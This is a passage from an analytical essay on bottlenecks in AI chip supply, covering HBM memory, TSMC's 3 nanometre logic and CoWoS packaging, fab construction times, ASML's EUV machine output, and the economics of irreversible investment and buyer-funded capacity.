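Nvidia's HBM purchases rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion while the whole market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion, so Nvidia's increase equaled more than 90% of the market's growth. The other three designers had to expand mainly by taking supply that had previously gone to Chinese firms and others.

### Why logic was a softer limit

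TSMC's leading-edge fabs were busy in 2024 and 2025 too, but AI chips used little of their output. Epoch AI's announcement puts the four designers' share of leading-edge logic at about 11% in both years. Its detailed method gives 7% for 2024 and 10% for 2025, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate gives 12% for 2025. By any of these figures, roughly nine tenths of the wafers went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Apple probably used more 3 nanometre wafers than the four AI designers combined.

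A buyer with a small share of a large market can grow at other buyers' expense. If AI designers use 11% of the wafers and want twice as many, the other customers have to give up about an eighth of theirs. AI designers could afford to outbid those customers, since logic was only $7 billion of the $52 billion they spent on components. In HBM, they had almost no other buyers to outbid by the end of 2025, and taking every remaining stack would have increased the four designers' supply by only about 3%.

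Memory makers can increase HBM supply by switching some production from ordinary DRAM, which starts out on similar wafers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin. At a ratio of four, the same wafers would yield a quarter less HBM than at three. Makers also have less reason to switch in 2026, because the shortage has made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM.

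### What changes with the move to 3 nanometres

Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process from TSMC's 5 nanometre family, and its Rubin chips use a 3 nanometre process. Google's and Amazon's newest chips have also moved to 3 nanometres, and AMD's moved earlier. Many of the parts around these chips have moved too, including the general-purpose processor in each Rubin system and the switches that connect the GPUs. Several companies that once used different processes are now competing for the same one.

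Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The 2026 figure is not comparable with Epoch AI's 11% for a year earlier, which is a share of 3 and 5 nanometre wafers combined and covers only AI chips. SemiAnalysis counts 3 nanometre wafers alone and includes the processors and network chips that support the GPUs. Even so, AI buyers have less room to increase their supply by outbidding others as their share grows. If their share is s, taking all the rest would increase their supply by (1 − s)/s, which falls as s rises.

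| Component | AI's share | Increase if AI buyers took all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic, 2025 | 11% | About 810% |
| 3 nm logic, 2026 | Just under 60% | About 70% |
| CoWoS, end of 2025 | 84% | 19% |
| 3 nm logic, 2027 | 86% | 16% |
| HBM, end of 2025 | 97% | 3% |

These are upper limits, since Apple will not give up all its wafers at any likely price. By 2027, 3 nanometre logic capacity would be about as hard to take from other buyers as packaging capacity was at the end of 2025. After that, making more AI chips would require increasing total wafer production, and so more clean rooms and machines.

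TSMC is trying to get more out of its existing fabs. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was converting 5 nanometre machines to 3 nanometre work and moving some production between processes. It is also adding three 3 nanometre fabs. In *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, a forecast by the market researcher IDC, Zeng (2026) gives TSMC's capacity target as 165,000 wafers a month, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's shipments at the end of 2025.

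Some phone makers are moving from TSMC's 3 nanometre process to its 2 nanometre process, which frees 3 nanometre wafers for AI chips. TSMC's 2 nanometre chips brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC expects to double their output in 2027. But AI chip designers want the 2 nanometre process too. AMD's next AI chip, the MI400, uses it for the dies that do the calculating.

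### Packaging capacity has doubled, but packages are larger

CoWoS has grown much faster than 3 nanometre logic, partly because it needs no EUV machines, which TrendForce says cost more than $150 million each. The table's figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The estimated range for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), the 2027 target from Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), and the 2028 plan from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

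| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (target) | About 200,000 or more |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 |

Outside packaging companies could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Forecasts of CoWoS capacity have repeatedly been too low. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, expected TSMC to have capacity for 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC later planned for 110,000, and Eastmoney reports that the figure has passed 130,000. Some in the industry expect capacity to reach 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, up to a year ahead of the date in the table.

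Doubling the number of wafers will not double the number of packaged chips, because the packages are getting larger. Packaging engineers measure them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 850 square millimetres. 张, in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages of five reticles and is developing versions of nine and 14. A five-reticle package has more than two and a half times the area of the H100-type package in the worked example, so far fewer fit on each wafer. Each larger package usually does more computing, so computing power per wafer falls by less than the number of chips.

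### Which component binds in late 2026?

Analysts disagree about which component limits chip output. Chiam and colleagues argued in March that wafers had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck. They expected TSMC's 3 nanometre lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year, and described CoWoS as "tight but easing". They think TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match its wafer supply, since packaging capacity is useless without dies to package. Growth rates since then support their view. CoWoS capacity has risen by more than 80% in 2026, against about a quarter for 3 nanometre wafers, although the supply of those wafers for AI chips has grown faster than that because AI's share of them is rising.

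TSMC has not reported that its wafer shortage is easing. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was expanding.

Epoch AI gave more weight to memory. In May it reported that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out and that the shortage was likely to last through 2027, with logic becoming a more serious limit over the next few years. Nvidia's behaviour supports this view. By August it was considering shorter HBM stacks for Rubin Ultra, and a designer would have little reason to put less memory on each chip if it had enough memory but too few logic dies. Even Chiam and colleagues expected that if AI designers got logic wafers that had been going to phone makers, they would soon need more HBM.

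The evidence on packaging is mixed. In June, TrendForce cited institutional investors who expected the CoWoS shortfall to shrink from about 20% of demand to 10% by the end of 2026. A month later, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3 and 2 nanometre logic and CoWoS were all still in short supply in September. In late October, Tom's Hardware relayed a report, which TSMC had not confirmed, that the company might raise the price of CoWoS by as much as 20% (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). TSMC would be unlikely to consider such an increase if it expected spare capacity soon.

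Memory and 3 nanometre logic look like slightly tighter limits than packaging for the industry as a whole. The three are close enough that a large increase in any one of them would probably add few chips, as in the worked example. The bottleneck also differs between companies, because designers reserve components well in advance. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly half of the 2026 total. A smaller designer might have enough memory and logic but no packaging capacity.

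The position of Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, changed within months. In June its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that it had secured its supply for 2026 and 2027 (DIGITIMES, *博通3QFY26 AI營收預估爆冷 陳福陽打消疑慮直言已確保今明兩年供應*, 2026). In September he told analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips but was unsure whether customers would have data centres ready for them (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). In October he named capital as the biggest constraint, ahead of memory chips (KSL, *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*).

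By 4 December, Broadcom needed more wafers from TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. It was also short of printed circuit boards and of the optical components that carry data between machines as light. Tan's earlier assurance may have been accurate, since Broadcom could have had enough supply for its forecast but too little for the orders that followed. The possible bottlenecks therefore extend beyond logic, memory and packaging. Epoch AI counts circuit boards under "other parts", a category that made up only a tenth of component spending in 2025, and does not include optics in its accounts.

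## Fabs and lithography machines: how new capacity is added

TSMC has to add capacity to give Broadcom more wafers without giving another customer fewer. C.C. Wei says it takes two to three years to build a new fab and another one to two years to ramp it up, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. Economists call the delay between a decision to invest and the first usable output the "time to build." For a fab, much of that time is spent putting up the building and waiting for the machines, which can happen at the same time.

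### From decision to usable wafers

A chipmaker first needs a site with plenty of electricity and water, and permission to build on it. In Taiwan, TSMC mostly builds in science parks where the government has already prepared the land and utilities. Arizona had few rules written for chip plants. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that the company had spent $35 million drawing up 18,000 rules, and that each step took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

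Builders then put up the structure and fit out the clean room. Fans and filters go above it, and pumps and pipes for gases, chemicals and water go below. Heavy foundations keep vibration away from the lithography machines.

Once the clean room is ready, technicians install the machines and connect them to the pipes and pumps. Engineers then qualify each machine by running test wafers through it, measuring the films and patterns it leaves, and adjusting it until the results match those of a machine that already works. Later they send wafers through the full manufacturing sequence, and customers test the finished chips for reliability.

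The first wafers from a new line contain many faulty chips. A simple formula for yield, the share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61% of dies measuring one square centimetre work, but under 2% of dies the size of an H100's. Cutting defects to 0.1 raises the two yields to 90% and 44%. Designers can do better than the formula by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Large AI chips still gain far more than small phone chips as a line improves. A wafer takes three months or more to pass through every step, so engineers can wait that long for the full result of a change. A new fab that copies an established process starts with much lower defect rates than the first fab to use it.

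The table gives rough ranges for a leading-edge fab.

| Step | Typical time | Cost | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | A few months to two years | Small share of the total | Design of the fab, early tool orders |
| Building and clean room | 14 to 30 months | 20–30% of the total | Toolmakers build the machines |
| Ordering and delivery of tools | One to two years or more | 70–80% of the total | Permits and construction |
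| Installation and qualification | 9 to 24 months | Mostly labour and test wafers | Later tools arrive while engineers test earlier ones |
| Rise in yield and output | One to two years | Wages, materials and idle equipment | Installation in the next part of the fab |

Because the building and the tools can proceed together, the slower of the two sets the date:

time to first wafers = the longer of (permits + building) and (wait for tools), + installation and qualification

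If permits and construction take 30 months and the tools arrive after 18, faster delivery would not help, because there would be nowhere to put the machines. If the wait for tools grows to 36 months, the clean room would stand empty for six months, and finishing it sooner would not bring production forward.

### What recent fabs took and cost

TSMC's fabs in Tainan and Arizona show how much the timings vary. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for tools at the second and third Arizona fabs, and the production date for the second comes from 张.

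| Fab | Construction began | Tools began to arrive | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first 5 nm fab | January 2018 | Early 2019 | Spring 2020 |
| Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | Late 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) |
| Arizona, third fab | April 2025 | September 2027 (plan) | Mid-2028 to late 2029, if installation takes as long as at the first two |

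The Tainan fab went from groundbreaking to volume production in a little over two years, while the first Arizona fab took about three and a half. Most of the difference came after the tools began to arrive. TSMC said in 2023 that Arizona had too few workers skilled enough to install them, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. The second Arizona fab's long schedule is weak evidence of how fast TSMC can build, because the company chose in early 2024 to postpone production there.

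Some of TSMC's newer schedules look much shorter. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced a 3 nanometre fab in Tainan that would start volume production in the first half of 2027, about a year after the call. In October he announced another for the first half of 2028. He says a fab takes at least two years to build, so some of the work had probably begun before the announcements. The sites are also part of an existing cluster, with utilities and experienced staff nearby.

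Costs also vary. In 2022, TSMC put its total investment in the Tainan complex, which has eight fabs for 5 and 3 nanometre chips, at NT$1.86 trillion (about $60 billion), or roughly $7.5 billion per fab. In Arizona, it first budgeted $65 billion for three fabs. More recently, Wei said that an extra $100 billion would pay for "probably" four or more fabs, including packaging plants (TSMC), or at most $25 billion each. The fabs differ in size and process, so the ratio between these figures overstates how much more it costs to build in America.

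Construction costs far more in the United States than in Taiwan. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, estimated in 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much. At that ratio, a hypothetical $10 billion Taiwanese fab with a $2 billion building would cost $16–18 billion in Arizona if the machines cost the same. The building would account for at least half of the total, compared with a fifth in Taiwan.

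Builders are also scarce. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that the Arizona project is projected to create more than 40,000 construction jobs over its life, and TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide.

### How an EUV machine works

EUV lithography machines have the longest and most specialised supply chain of any tool in a fab. In each machine's light source, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. A laser hits each droplet first with a weak pulse that flattens it, then with a much stronger one that turns it into plasma, a hot ionised gas that gives off EUV light.

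Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine sends the beam through a vacuum and focuses it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of thin layers of silicon and molybdenum and reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The mask, which carries the pattern, is also a mirror. The mask and the wafer move in step as the light scans the pattern, at a quarter of its original size, onto one part of the wafer after another.

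Photoresist needs a certain dose of light before it changes. A brighter source delivers that dose sooner, so the wafer can move faster. The source's power therefore largely determines how many wafers the machine can expose in an hour. Doubling the required dose roughly halves the speed of the exposure itself.

### Why ASML cannot quickly build many more

ASML assembles the machine from more than 100,000 parts and buys from about 5,000 suppliers, but some parts have only one supplier. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Zeiss says that if a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. A new supplier would need years to learn to make either part, and Zeiss can't make more mirrors without specialised machines to polish and measure them.

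Once the modules reach Veldhoven, ASML's staff assemble and test the whole machine, take it apart, ship it and reassemble it in the customer's fab. This work currently seems to be the tightest limit on output. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that JPMorgan analysts met ASML's chief financial officer in September 2026 and concluded that the speed of EUV assembly, not the supply chain, was holding back output.

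If assembly is the limit, ASML can raise output by assembling each machine faster, without waiting for a new building. In a made-up example, 30 assembly bays that each take six months per machine would finish 60 machines a year, and cutting the time to four and a half months would raise that to 80. ASML was trying to shorten assembly times in October, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). Its suppliers would also have to keep up, and the JPMorgan note does not show that Zeiss could support much more output than is now planned.

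ASML already plans large increases in capacity. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. A fab also needs immersion machines, the most advanced of the older deep-ultraviolet kind. ASML gave the same percentages for these, starting from about 130 in 2026.

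By October these increases no longer looked like enough. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand" of customers, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), so ASML was looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. A month earlier, ASML had told the JPMorgan analysts that it was nearly sold out for 2027 and that most new orders were for delivery in 2028.

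A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine in late 2026 may wait well over a year for it, unless it reserved a place earlier. That is long enough to delay a fab whose building is nearly finished, but probably not one where construction has just started.

### From machines to wafers

A wafer goes back to an EUV machine once for each layer, or part of a layer, that needs EUV. Each visit is a pass. The number of wafers that one machine can support is

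wafers a month = passes per hour × 730 hours × share of time running ÷ passes per wafer

ASML rates its current standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, but that assumes a fairly low dose of light and continuous work. Chipmakers use higher doses and spend time on loading and checks, so suppose a machine averages 100 passes an hour when it is running, and runs 90% of the time. In a 730-hour month, it makes 100 × 730 × 0.9, or 65,700, passes. If a 3 nanometre wafer needs 20 passes, the machine supports about 3,300 wafers a month.

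| Case | Passes per hour | Time running | Passes per wafer | Wafers a month per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 100 | 90% | 20 | 3,300 |
| 3 nm logic at the rated maximum | 220 | 100% | 20 | 8,000 |
| A more complex process | 100 | 90% | 25 | 2,600 |
| 5 nm logic | 100 | 90% | 14 | 4,700 |
| Recent DRAM | 100 | 90% | 5 | 13,100 |

The numbers of passes are approximate, since chipmakers rarely publish them and each process has several versions. Converting 5 nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres, as TSMC is doing, reduces the number of wafers that the same EUV machines can print, because each newer wafer needs more passes. The EUV time that printed 10,000 of the older wafers is enough for only 7,000 of the newer ones.

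EUV use per chip is rising across the industry, according to the JPMorgan note. If the average wafer goes from 20 EUV passes to 25, the industry needs 25% more EUV capacity to make the same number of wafers. High-NA machines, ASML's newest type, could reverse some of this increase. They collect light over a wider range of angles and can print some patterns in one pass that take a standard machine two or more. But 张 reports that TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030.

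By the same calculation, TSMC would need about ten machines, each supporting 3,300 wafers a month, to raise its 3 nanometre output from about 133,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to its target of 165,000. That is less than a sixth of the 65 machines ASML can make in 2026. If the machines ran at half the assumed speed, TSMC would need about 20. But TSMC also needs machines for its 2 nanometre process, and Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel want some of the 65 too.

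### A 30% rise in deliveries and the stock of machines

ASML's new machines add to those chipmakers already have, so a 30% rise in its yearly output does not increase the total by 30%. ASML sold 302 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025, including 48 in 2025, and only a few dozen before that. Chipmakers probably still use most of them, so about 300 is a reasonable estimate of the installed stock at the end of 2025. The next table adds ASML's planned capacity to that estimate, assuming chipmakers retire no machines.

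| Year | New machines | Rise in deliveries | Stock at year-end | Rise in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 35% | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 30% | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 30% | 560 | 24% |

If ASML had kept deliveries at 65 in 2027, the stock would have reached 430 machines instead of 450. The 30% increase in deliveries therefore adds 20 machines, or less than 5%, to the stock. If deliveries kept rising by 30% a year, the stock's growth rate would slowly approach 30%, but it would still be only 24% in 2028.

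EUV capacity is growing faster than the number of machines, because new machines are faster. If the 300 older machines have an average rated speed of 160 wafers an hour, the 65 new ones, rated at 220, would raise total capacity by about 30% in 2026. Part of that gain would be lost if each wafer needed more passes.

A lithography machine that ASML ships in December counts toward that year's deliveries but produces no saleable wafers until well into the next year. Many of the machines ASML delivers in late 2026 will therefore affect chip supply only from the second half of 2027.

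### Upgrades to machines already in use

ASML can also add capacity by selling faster modules, software and brighter light sources for machines that customers already own. For example, an upgrade raised the output of its current standard model from 195 wafers an hour to 220, a gain of 13%.

If upgrades made half of the 365 installed machines 13% faster, that would add as much capacity as about 24 extra machines, slightly more than the 20 that ASML adds by raising its 2027 deliveries from 65 to 85. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €2.8 billion in the second and €3.3 billion in the third, when demand for productivity upgrades took them above the company's forecast.

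Upgrading an EUV machine requires no new clean room or foundations, but technicians have to stop the machine to install the parts. Some older models cannot take the newest parts. An upgrade also does not raise the fab's output if the etching and deposition tools next to the machine are already working at full speed.

Larger improvements are further off. In early 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, compared with about 600 watts in current machines. It expects such a source to let a machine process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, 50% more than today.

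### Is the limit now machines rather than buildings?

On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. At the ceremony, Wei told customers that he had no more wafers to share. He said he had invited the toolmakers "because they did not give us enough tools". He picked out three executives in the audience: Fouquet of ASML, Prabu Raja of Applied Materials (which makes deposition and other process equipment), and Tim Archer of Lam Research. He told customers to remember their faces and to press them, rather than TSMC, for supply.

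TechSpot describes Wei's remarks as a joke about a real constraint. He ended more seriously, saying that TSMC kept expanding while the toolmakers "continue to be short of delivery". TechSpot concludes that machines, rather than the buildings that house them, now limit the output of advanced chips.

ASML's October statement and a change in what TSMC tells investors both support Wei. In July, Huang said TSMC did not foresee "any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans (TSMC). In the corresponding October statement, he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight and left out the sentence about bottlenecks. TSMC also expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports.

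A shortage of tools has not delayed the published schedule for TSMC's second Arizona fab. Wei said in April that construction was complete but that tools were not due to start moving in until the fourth quarter. That gap does not necessarily mean tools were scarce, because a finished structure may still need months of clean-room work and TSMC had planned a late start there. TSMC has since moved its date for volume production slightly earlier, from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter.

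The toolmakers could also reply that TSMC ordered late. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), a TSMC senior vice-president said at a trade show in September that the company's forecast of the equipment it would need had nearly doubled within six months. ASML and its suppliers can hardly double their output in that time. TSMC had been used to slower growth, as its total capacity had historically risen by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year.

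EUV is unlikely to be the whole problem, because the planned rise in 3 nanometre output needs only 10 to 20 machines. Wei also named Applied Materials and Lam Research, with good reason, because a wafer must go through their tools many times between EUV passes.

Wei's claim is plausible in a limited form for 2027. TSMC has or will soon have clean rooms in Tainan and Arizona, and with more tools it could probably fill them faster than it now plans. The claim is much less convincing for 2028 and after. The third Arizona fab will not be ready for tools until September 2027, and the site for the fourth was still being prepared in July 2026. Even if machines were delivered promptly, those sites could not produce wafers next year.

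The fifth fab has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If its construction takes as long as the third fab's, about 29 months, the clean room will be ready for machines around May 2029. Some of ASML's customers are already asking to place orders for that year.

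## Why high prices do not bring new capacity quickly

A chipmaker that orders machines for 2029 has to guess what its chips will sell for that year and for several years after. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at around $20 billion. If prices turn out lower than the chipmaker guessed, it cannot get most of that money back. A clean room has few other uses, and the only likely buyers for the machines are other chipmakers, which will have idle machines of their own in a slump.

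### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that a firm may sensibly put off a profitable project if it can't undo the investment but can postpone it. Under those conditions, the firm can't rely on the rule that business schools teach, which is to invest whenever the expected income, discounted to today's value, is at least as large as the cost.

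His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The firm discounts future income at 10% a year and can build the factory instantly.

Build now: −800 + 100 + 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … = −800 + 1,100 = $300

Wait a year and build only if the price rises: ½ × (−800/1.1 + 150/1.1 + 150/1.1² + …) = ½ × (−727 + 1,500) = $386

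Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $86 more because, if the price falls, the firm can avoid spending $800 on a factory worth only $550.

A shortage raises today's price, but this makes waiting to build more costly only if the new factory can be ready at once. If this year's widgets sell for $200 and later prices stay the same, building a factory that is ready now is worth $400, which is more than waiting is worth. But a factory that takes a year to build sells nothing at this year's price, however high it is.

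| This year's price | Construction time | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | $300 | $386 |
| $200 | None | $400 | $386 |
| $100 or $200 | One year | $200 | $318 |

When a factory takes a year to build, a high price today matters only as a sign of high prices later. Building is profitable on average if the chance of the $150 price is above 30%, but the firm does better to wait unless that chance is above about 82%. Chipmakers face the same problem with a longer delay. A fab that TSMC starts now will sell its first wafers around 2029, so 2026 prices will have little bearing on what it earns.

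A firm that builds in stages has more chances to hold back. Majd and Pindyck model projects in which the firm can pause between outlays, and find that this magnifies the effect of uncertainty on investment. A chipmaker can construct the building first and decide later about buying the tools, which cost much more. This is a cheap way to prepare for a boom when tools are easy to get, but it is risky in 2026 because the waits for EUV machines are long.

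Pindyck notes that a firm may need to build before a competitor takes the market, and the three HBM makers are competing for the same few customers. In his example, all the uncertainty also ends after one year. Nobody will know by December 2027 what AI chips will be worth in 2035, so a chipmaker that waited for certainty would never build. The model is better for explaining why chipmakers want prices well above break-even before they commit than for predicting how long they will wait.

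### Memory makers remember 2023

Memory makers have more reason than most to fear a fall in prices. Ordinary DRAM from one maker is much like DRAM from another, so its price depends heavily on supply and demand. When prices are high, all the makers expand at about the same time, and the new fabs open together a few years later. By then the cost of the fabs is sunk, so each maker keeps producing as long as the price covers materials, power and wages, even if it never recovers what it spent on the fab.

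The last slump began in 2022, when sales of PCs and phones fell after the pandemic and customers used up their stocks of chips instead of buying more. SK Hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won. Micron's revenue halved in its 2023 financial year. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Samsung cut production in 2023.

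Those cuts probably made the present shortage worse. A fab that a memory maker cancelled in late 2022 would probably have added output in 2025 and 2026. The makers could hardly have foreseen the shortage, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and HBM was then a small part of their business.

### How caution adds up along the chain

Cloud companies' demand for AI chips reaches Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, only through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and each supplier decides how much of its customer's forecast to believe. Suppose cloud companies tell Nvidia that they will need 60% more chips in two years. If each supplier plans for four fifths of the growth its customer forecasts, Nvidia prepares for 48%, TSMC for 38%, ASML for 31% and Zeiss for 25%. Each supplier's discount is modest, but Zeiss prepares for well under half of the growth that cloud companies expect.

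Suppliers are sensible to discount orders somewhat, because buyers in a shortage often order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. If every supplier believed every order, the industry would build too much capacity. But suppliers at the far end of the chain can't easily tell an inflated order from a real one.

Toolmakers also face larger swings in demand than chipmakers do. A chipmaker with 100 machines might normally buy ten a year. If it buys 20 instead, the toolmaker's orders double, but the chipmaker ends the year with only 9% more capacity than it would have had (120 machines rather than 110). If it then needs only five machines the next year, orders fall by 75% even though its capacity is still growing. A toolmaker that built enough assembly space for the peak would have most of it empty a year later.

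C.C. Wei told reporters in June that toolmakers blamed the equipment shortage on a lack of components from their own suppliers (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). But JPMorgan's analysts heard at ASML in September that the limit was slow assembly, not parts. The two accounts may both be right, since Wei was speaking of toolmakers in general.

### Are suppliers holding back on purpose?

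A large supplier may also add capacity slowly to keep prices high. Suppose a memory maker sells 40 of the market's 100 units at $10 each, and adding five units would lower the price to $9. Its revenue would rise from $400 to $405, a gain of only $5. A newcomer with no existing sales would get $45 in revenue from the same five units. Each supplier gains more from keeping supply tight when there are fewer suppliers.

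The suspicion has a precedent, since Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. High prices alone don't prove that they are doing anything similar now. In a separate paper on antitrust, Pindyck argues that a firm gives up the option to wait when it invests, and that this loss is as real a cost as a machine or a factory. Prices far above the cost of new capacity can therefore result from caution as well as from abuse of market power.

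The chipmakers' spending is better evidence, and most of it suggests that they are not deliberately holding back capacity. SK Hynix has ordered 11.9 trillion won ($7.9 billion) of EUV equipment for delivery by the end of 2027, the largest such order that any ASML customer has disclosed, according to 3DTested's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. The order should pay for about 30 machines, a fifth of ASML's planned production capacity for 2026 and 2027 combined. TSMC would gain the most from restraint because it dominates advanced logic, yet it is publicly pressing toolmakers to deliver more.

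Restraint may still partly explain how the shortage arose. If there had been more competitors, one might have built spare memory capacity in 2023 to try to gain market share. Restraint explains much less about the shortage in 2027, when chipmakers want more machines than the toolmakers can supply.

### Buyers offer to carry the risk

If fear of a slump keeps suppliers from building, buyers can offer to bear some of the loss. Big tech firms have made offers, unprecedented in the memory industry, to fund SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Some of the lines would be reserved for the customers who paid for them, and one proposal concerned the large fab complex SK Hynix is building in Yongin. Some proposals reportedly include equity stakes,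 according to Asia Business Daily, which also notes that memory buyers used to have more bargaining power than suppliers and often pushed prices down.

More conventional arrangements are also spreading. Suppliers and customers have discussed prepayments of 30% to 40%, and contracts with minimum and maximum yearly prices. Samsung describes some of its recent long-term agreements, unlike earlier ones, as "binding". By May, even three-to-five-year agreements may no longer have been enough to secure supply, according to TrendForce's *Big Tech Reportedly Moves In on SK hynix* (2026).

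In Pindyck's example, a customer who wanted the factory built at once would have to make the deal worth at least $86 more to the firm, to make up for the flexibility it gives up. A guaranteed price of at least $80 would be more than enough, because it would raise the value of building now from $300 to $450. But if the contract also capped the price at $120, the average price would be back at $100 and building now would again be worth $300, less than waiting. Similarly, Pindyck notes that a firm could lock in the expected price on a futures market and would still do better to wait. A contract with both a floor and a cap encourages a firm to build now only if the floor raises the average price by more than the cap lowers it, or if the firm fears ruin and not just a lower average return.

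SK Hynix has been cautious about customers' offers of funding. It has plenty of cash, and two of Reuters' sources said the funding could tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to sell to them at lower prices. Suppliers also worry about regulators, and about backing a customer that loses the AI race. SK Hynix's reluctance is consistent with protecting its bargaining position, but also with having nothing to sell, since one source put its available capacity at "essentially zero".

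Chip buyers can afford to fund new capacity. Microsoft expects to spend $190 billion on capital projects this year, more than nine times Bown and Wang's figure for the cost of a fab. But while EUV machines are scarce, a customer that pays for one at SK Hynix mostly changes which chipmaker receives it. The larger benefit comes later, if firm commitments persuade ASML and its suppliers to expand further.

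Prepayments and guarantees also move the risk of a slump to the buyers, many of which are borrowing heavily. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be over twice as much as the year before and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the chip company's products.

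The warning matters for chip supply because a purchase guarantee protects a chipmaker only if the buyer can honour it. If AI earnings disappoint, chip prices will fall just as buyers find it harder to meet their contracts, and a memory maker would lose its protection when it needed it. A non-refundable advance payment is safer than a promise to buy. The largest cloud companies could probably meet their commitments in a bad year, but an AI start-up that depends on new investment every few months might not.

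### Know-how as a second limit

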